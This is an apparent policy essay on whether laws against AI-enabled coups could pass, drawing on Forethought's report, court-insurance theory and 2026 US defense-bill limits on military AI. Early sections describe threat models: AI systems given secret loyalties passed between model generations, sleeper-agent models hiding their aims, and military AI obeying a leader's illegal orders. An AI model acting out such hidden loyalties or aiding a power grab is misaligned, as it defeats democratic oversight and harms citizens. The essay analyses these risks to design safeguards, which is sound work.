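# Political feasibility of laws against AI-enabled seizures of power

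## What these laws are meant to prevent, and who would have to pass them

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group that relies on AI systems instead of human supporters. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how one could happen. They think the most likely perpetrators are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (the companies or state programmes that build the most capable systems). They also think established democracies are at risk as well as fragile ones.

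Legislatures could forbid many of the steps that lead to an AI-enabled coup. But heads of state and military officials have a lot of influence over how laws are made and carried out. The practical question is therefore which limits could pass anyway, and which would still work under a hostile executive, meaning a president or government that wants to evade, repeal or ignore a limit on its own power. Most of the relevant proposals, votes and court rulings come from the United States.

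### How AI could take the place of supporters

Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. All of them needed people to carry weapons and run ministries, as ordinary dictatorships do. The researchers argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this constraint, and name three risk factors.

The most visible is *singular loyalty*, an AI workforce that obeys one leader. It can arise without a plot. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers amid rising tension with a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, the developers train them to follow both him and the law, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Some of the robots will then carry out illegal orders. Davidson went further in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, saying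 that under current US law it might be completely legal to program military robots to just follow the commander-in-chief. This was a remark in conversation, not a legal analysis, but a statute could fill the gap he described.

*Secret loyalty* is harder to legislate against. A secretly loyal system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. A chief executive who has replaced his engineers with AI could direct it to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation would then pass the allegiance on to the next, until models with it ran inside the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until a trigger appears. Davidson and colleagues concede that, when they wrote, the deception in such models was basic and easy to discover, and that it would have been very difficult to give a prominent model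 a secret loyalty unnoticed. They worry about what happens once AI does most AI development and few humans are left watching.

The remaining factor is *exclusive access*, where a few people control capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy that nobody else can match. In the paper's example, a government centralises AI development on national security grounds and reserves the strongest hacking tools for the president and a few officials. When the legislature opposes the president, he breaks into the military's AI systems, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

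Davidson and colleagues suggest a rule for each factor. To counter singular loyalty, no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup. To counter secret loyalty, armed forces should buy from several independent developers. To counter exclusive access, the strongest capabilities should be shared with auditors, legislators and others. They describe the list as preliminary. Their account assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields, and they make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

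### Coups, aggrandizement and routine misuse

In recent decades, most elected leaders who escaped the limits on their power did so without a coup. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) draws a distinction that matters for lawmakers between coups, executive coups and executive aggrandizement. A coup is an illegal attempt by military or other state elites to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution all at once. In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one by one through legal channels, usually with a vote or decree that can pass for a democratic mandate. Bermeo found five executive coups in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013, while aggrandizement became more common.

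In Turkey, one of her examples, the government increased its power over the courts without needing force. A referendum in 2010 gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

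In the AXRP interview, Davidson uses "executive coup" for the entire slow process, with Venezuela as his example. Bermeo's narrower usage, which separates executive coups from aggrandizement, is more useful here because suspending a constitution is plainly illegal, while dismantling it step by step mostly is not. A law that forbids coups, or that requires AI systems to refuse illegal orders, does little to stop a leader who first changes what is legal. The laws that are useful against aggrandizement are those that a bare majority cannot rewrite and those that forbid particular abuses of office in advance.

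AI makes those abuses easier. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader use them in full against chosen opponents. Each tax audit or licensing inquiry could be lawful on its own. The wrong is in singling out opponents, which is hard to prove.

Routine misuse, such as an agency secretly using AI to analyze citizens' messages or movements without legal authority, is a separate problem from a seizure of power. The courts still operate, the next election goes ahead, and the official responsible may only want a quick result. Often a law already prohibits the conduct, but the misuse is hard to detect, so the remedies are warrants, records that outsiders can inspect, and a way for the people harmed to sue.

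Remedies after the event are nearly useless against a coup, because a successful plotter will not be held to account in court. Law has to work earlier, by governing which AI systems the armed forces may buy, how developers train them and who may command them. The categories overlap. One scenario in the Forethought report starts with surveillance and selective litigation, moves on to a faked foreign cyberattack that justifies emergency powers, and ends with the head of state dissolving the legislature. A rule against unlawful surveillance would have obstructed that leader early on, which is a reason to count such rules as protection against coups even though they look modest.

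### What human staff have done to stop abuses

Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, carry it out slowly, or tell someone about it. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. In South Korea in 2024, military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Delay is probably more common than refusal, since any large bureaucracy slows down a leader whose staff dislike the task.

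Dependence on people also limits what a leader attempts. Davidson says in the interview that someone centralising power today has to offer justifications that supporters can rally behind, which rules out the most brazen moves. Soldiers belong to the society they are supposed to subdue. He recalls that a military regime in Ghana handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread.

Very little of this protection comes from statute. It depends on conscience, professional habit and fear of prosecution among thousands of people, all of whom would have to be persuaded or replaced. When a government hands their work to AI, the protection disappears unless someone deliberately builds a substitute. A model that follows instructions will draft a list of protesters just as it will draft the minutes of a meeting, and it will not report the request to a journalist.

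AI systems could in some respects be a better check on unlawful orders than the people they replace. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later post, argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they leave records that other systems can search for suspicious conduct. Developers could also train models to refuse unlawful orders more consistently than frightened conscripts do. Whether either happens depends on who writes the specification, and without a law that person is likely to answer to the leader the safeguards are meant to restrain.

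Partial safeguards may also fail. Davidson thinks a military coup succeeds by convincing everyone in uniform that it has already succeeded. In his view, a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of a tenth of the forces if the other nine tenths were designed to stand aside in a constitutional crisis. A law that only required military AI to stay neutral could therefore help the plotter.

Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that lawbreaking is sometimes good, noting that the United States began with an illegal secession. Davidson granted that even a careful rule binding AI to the law might lock in too much.

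### The people who would have to agree

A US president proposes legislation, signs or vetoes it, and directs the agencies that apply it. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. Senior officers and defense officials help write the internal rules on their own weapons and carry them out. So a limit on AI in government normally needs the cooperation of the people it limits. Company leaders are in a weaker position because they can lobby against a law but cannot veto it.

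In *Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman studied episodes in sixteen countries and concluded that an autocrat's control of the legislature "appears necessary" for concentrating executive power, though not sufficient. Once a leader has that control, a compliant legislature can rewrite the laws on courts, the press and elections, and it would readily do the same to a rule on AI procurement. Until then, limits can still originate in the legislature, so the time to pass such laws is before a leader who would break them has a majority.

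Several groups escape the difficulty, at least in part:

- Opposition parties do not control the government's AI and have every reason to fear it. Forethought, writing before the congressional elections of November 2026, noted that Congress might soon be in the hands of the party opposed to the president, which would strengthen the incentive for oversight. A minority party, however, can seldom pass anything alone.
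- Courts can block unlawful conduct without the president's consent, but only when someone with a right to sue brings a case.
- US states can bind their own police and agencies, and to some extent the companies within their reach. They cannot regulate the federal armed forces.
- Future candidates do not know who will hold office next, and may prefer a limit on everyone to the risk of facing an unlimited rival.

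Davidson and colleagues extend the reasoning about future candidates to everyone. They argue that even strong leaders gain from a general ban if they don't know who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is weakest for a sitting president, the person it most needs to persuade, because a president already knows who is in that position. Their stronger reply is that many people who might seize power would try only if the means were already available, so a safeguard that a determined leader could remove may still prevent most attempts.

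### Legal instruments and the three tests

US law offers several instruments, described here from the easiest to adopt and undo to the hardest. An agency memo is guidance that one part of the executive branch issues to others, and the office that issued it or the president can withdraw it at will. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and any president can revoke it alone. To repeal a regulation, an agency must normally publish its plan, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Only Congress can repeal a statute, with the president's signature or over a veto, although courts may strike it down. A constitutional amendment normally needs two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states, and undoing it takes another amendment.

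Davidson and colleagues say much the same of rules in general. They write that laws are "hard to establish, but hard to remove once established", while company policies are easy to establish and easy to remove. The Turkish case suggests that laws are hard to remove only for a leader who lacks the votes. Much of the current US position also depends on rules that are easy to remove. According to Forethought, the only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time.

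The value of a proposed limit depends on whether it can pass (*enactment*), whether it can outlast a hostile executive (*survival*), and whether someone outside the executive can make it effective (*enforcement*). These requirements can conflict, as they do for a rule that no federal agency may use AI to identify or track people because they take part in a lawful protest.

A president could issue the rule as an executive order with one signature, but the order would last only as long as the sitting president supported it, and a successor could revoke it on the first day. Enforcement would be almost entirely internal, because executive orders usually include a clause saying they create no right that a person can enforce in court. An official who ignored the order would risk trouble with a superior, but that superior may have asked for the monitoring.

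The same sentence is far harder to enact as a statute. It needs a majority in the House and, in the Senate, normally 60 of 100 votes for cloture, the motion that ends debate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The statute would survive a change of president. To repeal it over a united opposition, a party with narrow majorities would first have to abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule, which a simple majority of senators can do. A hostile executive can weaken the law more quietly by declaring a protest unlawful, or by reading "track" so narrowly that it excludes bulk analysis of phone data.

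Enforcement then depends on how the law is written. If only the Justice Department can act on a breach, the president's own appointees decide whether anything happens. A private right of action would let an injured person sue without waiting for a prosecutor. But the protester would still have to learn of the monitoring, and software may by then have replaced the analyst who might once have leaked it. So the statute would also need to require a log of each search and give someone outside the agency, such as a congressional committee or an independent auditor, the right to read it.

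## Why people in power sometimes agree to limit their own power

Legislators and presidents have often accepted limits on their own power, most visibly by creating courts that can strike down their laws. The leading explanation, called political insurance, is that incumbents expect to leave office one day and want protection from those who hold power after them. Nearly all the research is about courts, so applying it to AI laws requires extrapolation.

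### The theory and its rivals

Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, compared the United States, where two parties regularly replace each other, with Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party had governed for decades. He argued that politicians prefer independent judges when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them, and that otherwise they do better with judges they can manipulate. Consistent with this, Japan's Supreme Court had struck down legislation only about half a dozen times when Ginsburg (2002) surveyed the region in *Constitutional Courts in New Democracies*.

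Legal scholar Tom Ginsburg's *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* (2002) extends the argument to people writing constitutions. It treats constitution-writing as a two-stage game in which politicians first choose the institutions, then run in an election whose result they cannot foresee. They will choose judicial review if the probability of losing the election, multiplied by the average harm to them from losing, exceeds the harm to them from having judges who may decide against them.

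William Landes and Richard Posner had earlier argued that politicians want independent courts because such courts make legislative bargains last. Critics replied that a later legislature can repeal the bargain. Ginsburg accepts this for ordinary legislation but thinks constitutions are different because they are hard to amend. Most proposed limits on government AI are ordinary statutes, so they offer weaker insurance than the courts he studied.

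In *When the Devil Turns …*, Stephenson (2003) formally models rival parties that use an independent court to enforce mutual restraint. They keep supporting the court only if politics is competitive enough, the court's rulings are moderate enough, and the parties care enough about the future and dislike risk enough. Ginsburg illustrates dislike of risk with a party that would rather govern for one year with certainty than take a one-in-four chance of governing for four. Moderation also matters in drafting limits on AI, since a ban that stops an agency from doing its daily work gives every government a reason to repeal the ban.

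In a 2000 article on four constitutional revolutions, the political scientist Ran Hirschl argued that elites who are about to lose elections move decisions into courts that share their outlook, so that their policies last after they lose their majorities. Ginsburg cites him on Israel, where a secular Ashkenazi elite had dominated politics for decades. By 1992, Likud and Labor were alternating in power, an ultra-orthodox Sephardic party was growing, and many immigrants were arriving from the former Soviet Union. Secular politicians then passed two Basic Laws that let the Supreme Court void legislation.

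Both theories explain why politicians who expect to lose power would strengthen a court. But the insurance Ginsburg describes works best when both sides trust the court, whereas Hirschl's elites want one that favors them. Ginsburg's theory allows for this preference, because he says constitutional designers will be keener on judicial review the more loyal they think the judges are to them. An AI oversight board that a departing government filled with its allies would be closer to what Hirschl describes, and the next government would have good reason to abolish it.

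### A simple version of the calculation

The following is an illustration, with invented numbers. An incumbent expects to keep office with probability q. Unchecked power is worth G to the incumbent while in office and costs L when a rival holds it. A limit that binds everyone removes both, so it pays if

(1 − q)L > qG, or equivalently q < L/(L + G).

If L equals G, the threshold is one half, and only a party that expects to lose more often than it wins should accept the limit. If L is twice G, the threshold rises to two thirds. A party with a 60 percent chance of winning should then also accept, because it gives up an expected 0.6G and avoids an expected loss of 0.8G. L may well exceed G in practice, since being the target of a politically motivated prosecution probably hurts a party more than prosecuting an opponent helps it.

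This assumes that the limit will still exist when the rival takes over. If a statute has only an even chance of surviving a change of government, its protection counts for half as much. The chance of winning above which an incumbent refuses the limit then falls from two thirds back to one half, so the 60 percent favourite refuses. The same happens if the incumbent gives next term's losses only half weight. A limit that is harder to repeal may therefore appeal more to politicians who fear defeat, although it will put off those who are confident of winning.

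### What happened when politicians designed courts

Ginsburg tested the theory on eighteen post-communist countries. He used the gap in seat share between the two largest parties in the first election after each constitution as a stand-in for how confident the leading party had been. The theory implies that a wider gap should go with a weaker court. The results were in the expected direction for all three of his measures of court strength: the number of judges, the length of their terms, and whether citizens or ordinary courts could bring cases. Only the results for the number of judges and for an index combining all three measures were statistically significant.

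This evidence is thin because the sample is small, there is only one explanatory variable, and the number of judges is an odd measure of independence. The data also describe how courts were designed, which can differ a good deal from how they operate. For example, Belarus had the longest fixed terms in the sample, but few people would now cite its court as a check on its president.

The country studies are more persuasive. Chiang Kai-shek was sure of the presidency when his party dominated the drafting of the 1947 constitution, which Taiwan still uses, and that constitution gave the president the main role in appointing constitutional judges. In Mongolia, a strong ruling party let parliament reject the constitutional court's initial ruling in a case, which the full court could then restore only by a two-thirds vote. South Korea's 1987 constitution was negotiated by three factions of roughly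 equal strength, which split appointments to the constitutional court between the president, the legislature and the Supreme Court, and let ordinary citizens petition it. To the surprise of most observers, the South Korean court regularly struck down laws.

Countries may also adopt judicial review because other countries have it. Ginsburg's 2003 book, *Judicial Review in New Democracies*, describes constitutional review as a norm among drafters of democratic constitutions. Even Cambodia and Ethiopia wrote it into their constitutions, then left it unimplemented for years. Insurance against losing power therefore explains differences in the strength of courts better than it explains their existence.

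Mexico is the best-documented case of a ruling party limiting itself. The political scientist Jodi Finkel, in *Judicial Reform as Insurance Policy*, studied a reform that President Ernesto Zedillo sent to Congress on taking office in December 1994. His Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had ruled since 1929, but its official share of the presidential vote had fallen from 93.6 percent in 1976 to 48.7 percent in 1994. The reform allowed the Supreme Court to annul laws nationwide and required two thirds of the Senate to confirm each justice. But Zedillo limited the court's new power by requiring the votes of eight of the eleven justices to annul a law and giving legislators only 30 days to challenge a new one.

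The court used its powers anyway. In 2000 it unanimously ordered Zedillo to give Congress bank records about alleged illicit financing of PRI campaigns, including his own, and he complied. Finkel concedes that Zedillo may have been too close to the end of his term to resist. But the court also ruled against his successor, Vicente Fox, early in Fox's presidency.

Fear of defeat was only part of the reason for the reform. The PRI no longer had the two thirds of the lower house that it needed to amend the constitution, so it had to bargain for votes from the opposition National Action Party (PAN). Zedillo had proposed that 45 percent of a legislature's members should be able to challenge a law. The PAN got this lowered to a third, a share it already held in many northern state legislatures. This bargaining may be the more useful lesson for supporters of limits on government AI, since an opposition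 can demand a limit in return for its votes even when the incumbent doesn't fear losing power.

Finkel later wrote a book on judicial reform in Argentina, Peru and Mexico. According to a summary from her university, LMU, ruling parties often agreed to amend the constitution but then failed to pass the laws needed to carry out the amendment, unless they expected to lose power. Similarly, if a statute left an agency to write the rules on logging AI searches, the agency might never write them.

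### When unchecked power helps an incumbent win

Evidence from Russia and Ukraine points against the insurance theory. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* (Popova, 2010) examined court decisions in disputes over who could register as a candidate for parliament. Ukraine was more competitive than Russia, so under the theory its courts should have been more independent, but they were less independent. Popova argues that a weak incumbent has more to gain from obedient courts and cares about the outcome of more cases, and that competition in such countries does not make it riskier to pressure a judge.

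Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in other ways. *Politicians' Capacity to Pressure the Courts*, a chapter in Popova's 2012 book on the same subject, considers the rival explanation that Russia's judges had better structural protection. Popova also limits the claim to electoral democracies, not consolidated ones. In *The More Authoritarian, the More Judicial Independence*, Wang (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about China and Russia through a different argument, that competition weakens a regime's control over its local officials and so its ability to protect judges from interference.

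Popova's choice of candidate registration cases matters for AI because these rulings decide who is on the ballot, so a government that controls them improves its own chance of winning. The simple calculation above treats q as outside the incumbent's control, but in Ukraine the incumbent could partly change it.

The PRI's 1994 reform gave Mexico's Supreme Court a new power to annul laws, but not laws on electoral matters. This exclusion protected, among others, the rules that had given the party 74 percent of Senate seats on 48 percent of the vote. Finkel takes the exclusion as a sign that the PRI did not expect to control the reformed court. A 1996 reform partly lifted it, and in 1998 the court unanimously struck down a law in the state of Quintana Roo that would have guaranteed the PRI a majority of seats when it expected less than 40 percent of the vote.

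AI-assisted surveillance or selective enforcement could work like control over candidate registration. A government might use it to learn an opposition party's plans, or to tie up the party's donors in audits. In the illustration where L is twice G, an incumbent with an even chance of winning should accept a limit, giving up an expected 0.5G to avoid an expected loss of G. If unchecked use of the tool would raise that chance to 70 percent, the incumbent would give up 0.7G to avoid losing only 0.6G, and so refuses. At 95 percent, the incumbent would accept a limit only if L were more than nineteen times G.

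The problem is even worse than this, because the incumbent also values office for ordinary reasons such as policy and patronage. If a weaker tool raises the incumbent's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, the earlier calculation still favours the limit, which avoids a loss of 0.8G and gives up a gain of 0.6G. But if ordinary office is worth 3G, the limit also gives up another 0.3G by lowering the chance of winning ten points, and the incumbent is better off without it. Nobody knows how many points AI would add in a real election, and a gain of one or two would change few decisions. The incentive to accept limits shrinks as the gain grows, so the insurance argument is weakest for the most dangerous tools.

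AI could also raise L. If a rival with these tools could keep the losers out of power for good, defeat would be much worse and insurance against it more valuable. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, Epperly makes the related argument that electoral competition should matter more for judicial independence outside democracies because losing office there is much riskier. But leaders who fear losing can also cheat. *Electoral Uncertainty and Judicial Dependence* attributes interference in Ukraine's courts to the high stakes of winning elections and the low risk of punishment. Politicians did not fully control the courts, however, as Ukraine's Supreme Court had cancelled a fraudulent presidential election in 2004.

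Whether a frightened leader accepts limits as protection against rivals or secretly breaks them probably depends on the risk of getting caught. If AI replaces the officials who might have leaked the plan or refused to help, that risk falls, and cheating becomes more attractive than accepting limits.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will hold the tool

One obvious solution is to pass the limits early. In Ginsburg's model, insurance works as long as the politicians choosing the institutions do not know who will govern when those institutions begin to operate. The three South Korean factions were in that position. If each had one chance in three of winning, each could expect to benefit from a limit whenever L was more than half of G. The factions also restricted the presidency to a single term, and their leaders, Roh Tae-woo, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, each held it in turn.

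Davidson and colleagues' argument for a general ban relies on the same uncertainty, so it is stronger for future AI systems than for current ones. No one can be sure who will be in office when AI can replace most of an agency's staff or an army's soldiers, and the present government gives up little by writing limits on those systems now.

Legislators can recreate some of the uncertainty by delaying a limit until after the next presidential election, so that neither party knows whether it will bind its own president or its rival's. But the sitting president remains unrestrained in the meantime, and if existing tools already help to win elections, the president's party will not see the next one as an even contest. The winner may also try to repeal the limit before it takes effect. In Ginsburg's account, the parties want the bargain to hold when they make it, even if they would try to break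 it after winning, so early agreement does more to get a limit enacted than to keep it in force.

### Term limits, party loyalty and outgoing majorities

The calculation treats an incumbent as one person with a single probability of winning, q. A US president in a second term cannot be elected again, so q is zero and the formula implies that any limit is worth accepting. But if the limit starts at once, the president would certainly lose G for the rest of the term. L may also be small for a president who expects a friendly successor, or a pardon from one. Delaying the start of the limit avoids the loss of G but does not make L any larger. Term limits also give a leader who plans to ignore them no reason for restraint.

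Parties last longer than presidents, so they have more reason to think ahead. Within the PRI, Zedillo's network accepted that the party might lose power, while hardliners opposed giving anything up. In the United States, members of Congress have no term limits, and a senator who serves two or three terms will probably serve under presidents of both parties. Senators should therefore value insurance against losing power more than the president does.

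Party loyalty discourages politicians from limiting the power of a president from their own party. A limit benefits the whole party, but only years later, while a member who supports it may soon lose a primary for having crossed a popular president. Voters could reverse that incentive. *Court of Public Opinion* (Stephenson 2003) models a government that knows more than its voters and finds conditions under which the public will force it to cede power to the courts.

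Finkel infers from Mexico that a ruling party will put off limiting its own power until shortly before it might need the protection. The extreme case is a lame-duck majority, which has lost an election but stays in control until the winners take their seats. If the November 2026 elections change control of either chamber of Congress, the outgoing majority will have about two months left in control. If that majority belongs to the president's party, it would have little to insure against, because the party would keep the executive branch, and the AI systems in it, until January 2029.

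A party that has lost both the presidency and the legislature has a strong motive to strengthen the courts before it leaves office, but the winners will see what it is doing and may reverse it. In early 1801 the defeated Federalists used their last weeks in power to create new federal judgeships for President Adams to fill, and the incoming Republican majority abolished them the following year. In Mexico, the PAN bargained over the judicial reform and voted for it. When its candidate won the presidency in 2000, he inherited a court his own party had helped strengthen.

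## How a limit on government AI use could get through Congress

Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, but they control Congress until 3 January 2027, and President Trump, a Republican, stays in office after that. Congress has not yet finished the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The Senate's draft contains the limits on military AI that came closest to becoming law in 2026.

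### From bill to law

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, and most bills go no further because the committee never takes them up. If the committee does act, it amends the text in a markup session and votes on sending it to the full chamber. In the House, a simple majority can then pass it. In the Senate, the majority must first win a cloture vote, and often two, one to open debate and another to end it. Both chambers have to pass the same text, so if their versions differ, negotiators write a compromise and each chamber votes again. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

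A permitting law from the same autumn went through nearly all these steps. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), senators negotiated for the entire two-year Congress and released a text on 30 September. The Senate voted 73–25 to advance the bill on 9 November and passed it 63–32 ten days later. The House passed it unchanged on 1 December, and Trump signed it that week. The law restricts the government's power to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted, and it lets applicants sue if they think discriminatory policies are holding them up. Trump therefore signed a limit on his own branch, but as part of a bill he strongly supported for other reasons.

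Sponsors of AI limits seldom have a coalition like that, so they try to attach their provisions to a must-pass bill such as the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A provision inside it needs no floor time of its own. A president who would veto a free-standing limit on military AI has to veto weapons programmes and military pay along with it, and legislators who are nervous about the limit can say they voted for the troops. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the final NDAA as a likely vehicle for provisions on technology and supply chains that cannot advance on their own.

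The drawback is that negotiators can drop the provision in private, and a dispute over something else can stop the whole bill. Both risks were present in 2026.

### The bills that followed the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to let the military use their AI models for any lawful purpose. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic has challenged in court. Several Democrats responded with bills that would write those limits, or similar ones, into law.

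Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan acted first, introducing the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), the bill would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons.

On 2 June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which goes further on nuclear weapons by banning AI from targeting them as well as launching them. It would also require senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses, including lethal targeting and domestic surveillance, and to notify Congress. No other legislator had joined the bill when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts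 of it as amendments to the NDAA. Arms control advocates welcomed these efforts, but some told the online magazine Responsible Statecraft that the exceptions could make the bills ineffective. Gillibrand's bill exempts semi-autonomous systems, non-lethal systems and systems for "defensive purposes", a phrase that a hostile executive could interpret very broadly. The Trump administration has called most of its operations against Iran defensive.

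On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed the bill with the most detail on domestic misuse of AI. His Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would give a human commander the final say over autonomous weapons and require records of how targets were selected. It would also prohibit AI-enabled mass surveillance, and Schiff's office lists two provisions to close loopholes in that ban. The Defense Department could not buy personal data from brokers that the act would bar it from collecting itself, and the prohibitions would also apply to the logistics, intelligence and operational support it gives other federal agencies. Staff could report misuse anonymously. In June, PolicyRisk's bill tracker *HALO Act of 2026* (2026) listed the bill as introduced, the first stage of the process.

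Schiff's two extra provisions matter because all these bills regulate the Defense Department, so none of the bans would directly stop the FBI, the tax authority or the immigration service from using AI against a president's opponents. A ban on military surveillance would accomplish very little if the military could buy citizens' data commercially or analyse it for those agencies.

Also on 8 June, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act. Reed is the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the top Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon. Their bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI*. It would also ban the use of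 military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the United States, require privacy assessments, and keep AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam on another bill and took the idea into the committee as an amendment. The amendment would write into law the human-judgment requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. Kelly acted because on 5 June Trump had told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. The amendment would effectively override that instruction if it became law, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) point out in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

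The House sponsors include Republicans. In July, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would also write human oversight into law. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill exempts missile defense.

### What the Senate committee accepted

When the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version of the NDAA in June, its Republican majority accepted limits on AI in the base text, the draft the committee works from. Slotkin had expected this. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*), adding that a controversial provision would not have made it in.

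Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the language the committee accepted largely to the Coons-Reed bill, with substantial parts from the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase already in Directive 3000.09 that the Pentagon has never clearly defined. It makes the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in a repository.

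The committee's draft omits Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the rival bills. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and would create a new command for them. The Republican majority accepted conditions on a build-up it already wanted.

This helps explain why senators agreed to bind a president of their own party even though they had little to insure against. They also gave up little, because the text mostly turned existing policy into law and left the department to define "appropriate."

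The draft would do some good against a leader trying to seize power, but it would leave large gaps. The Pentagon could no longer drop the human-judgment rule on its own, and records of target selection would give investigators valuable evidence. But a requirement of human judgment leaves open whose judgment it must be. One loyal officer supervising a thousand drones might satisfy it, and under Slotkin's own bill the decision to launch nuclear weapons rests solely with the commander-in-chief. Rules that keep machines from acting without people protect against a president only to the extent that they keep enough people involved for some of them to refuse.

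The surveillance language has a similar weakness. A ban on *mass* surveillance may not cover close monitoring of three hundred opposition politicians, judges and journalists, probably the kind most useful to a plotter. Enforcement is also weak, because the draft assigns testing to the Pentagon's own operational test office, whose budget the administration has asked Congress to cut by two thirds.

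The House version is a less likely source of such limits. House sponsors of a human-control proposal introduced it as a separate bill on 17 July, six weeks after the House committee finished its NDAA. The versions differ most clearly on autonomous systems over the new command, which Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists as a Senate provision still in dispute. The head of the House Armed Services Committee signalled doubts about the command by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Neither *Defense Readout* nor the Legal 500 article lists the human-judgment rules among the main points of contention. That could mean both sides are content with the rules, or that nobody would fight hard to keep them.

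### The votes on the defense bill

The committee votes were the easier stage. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9. Republicans hold 14 of the Senate committee's 27 seats, so at least four Democrats voted in favour.

Floor votes on both bills split largely along party lines. On 14 July, a cloture motion to start debate in the Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, and the Senate never returned to the bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Democrats objected to the $1.15 trillion price and the war with Iran, and AI had little to do with their opposition. Kelly himself had voted against the bill in committee despite winning his amendment, saying that Congress could not write the administration "another blank check".

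Staff of the two committees began negotiating a compromise in September, so the Senate's negotiating position was a committee draft that the full Senate had never debated. This is legal and fairly common, but it means that a handful of senior members, mainly the chair and the top minority member of each committee, decide whether the AI provisions stay.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a final NDAA and negotiators had not released a compromise text, so nobody outside the talks could say which AI limits had survived. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step to advance a shell bill, a placeholder into which leaders can insert an agreed text. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the bill could combine stopgap funding,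 the NDAA and a farm bill. Thune said a text might come out that weekend.

If the NDAA does not become law before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, both versions lapse and the committees start again. The president could also use a pocket veto, which Congress cannot override. A bill dies this way if he leaves it unsigned and Congress adjourns for good before his ten days to act are up. A compromise that reached Trump after about 22 December could be vetoed this way.

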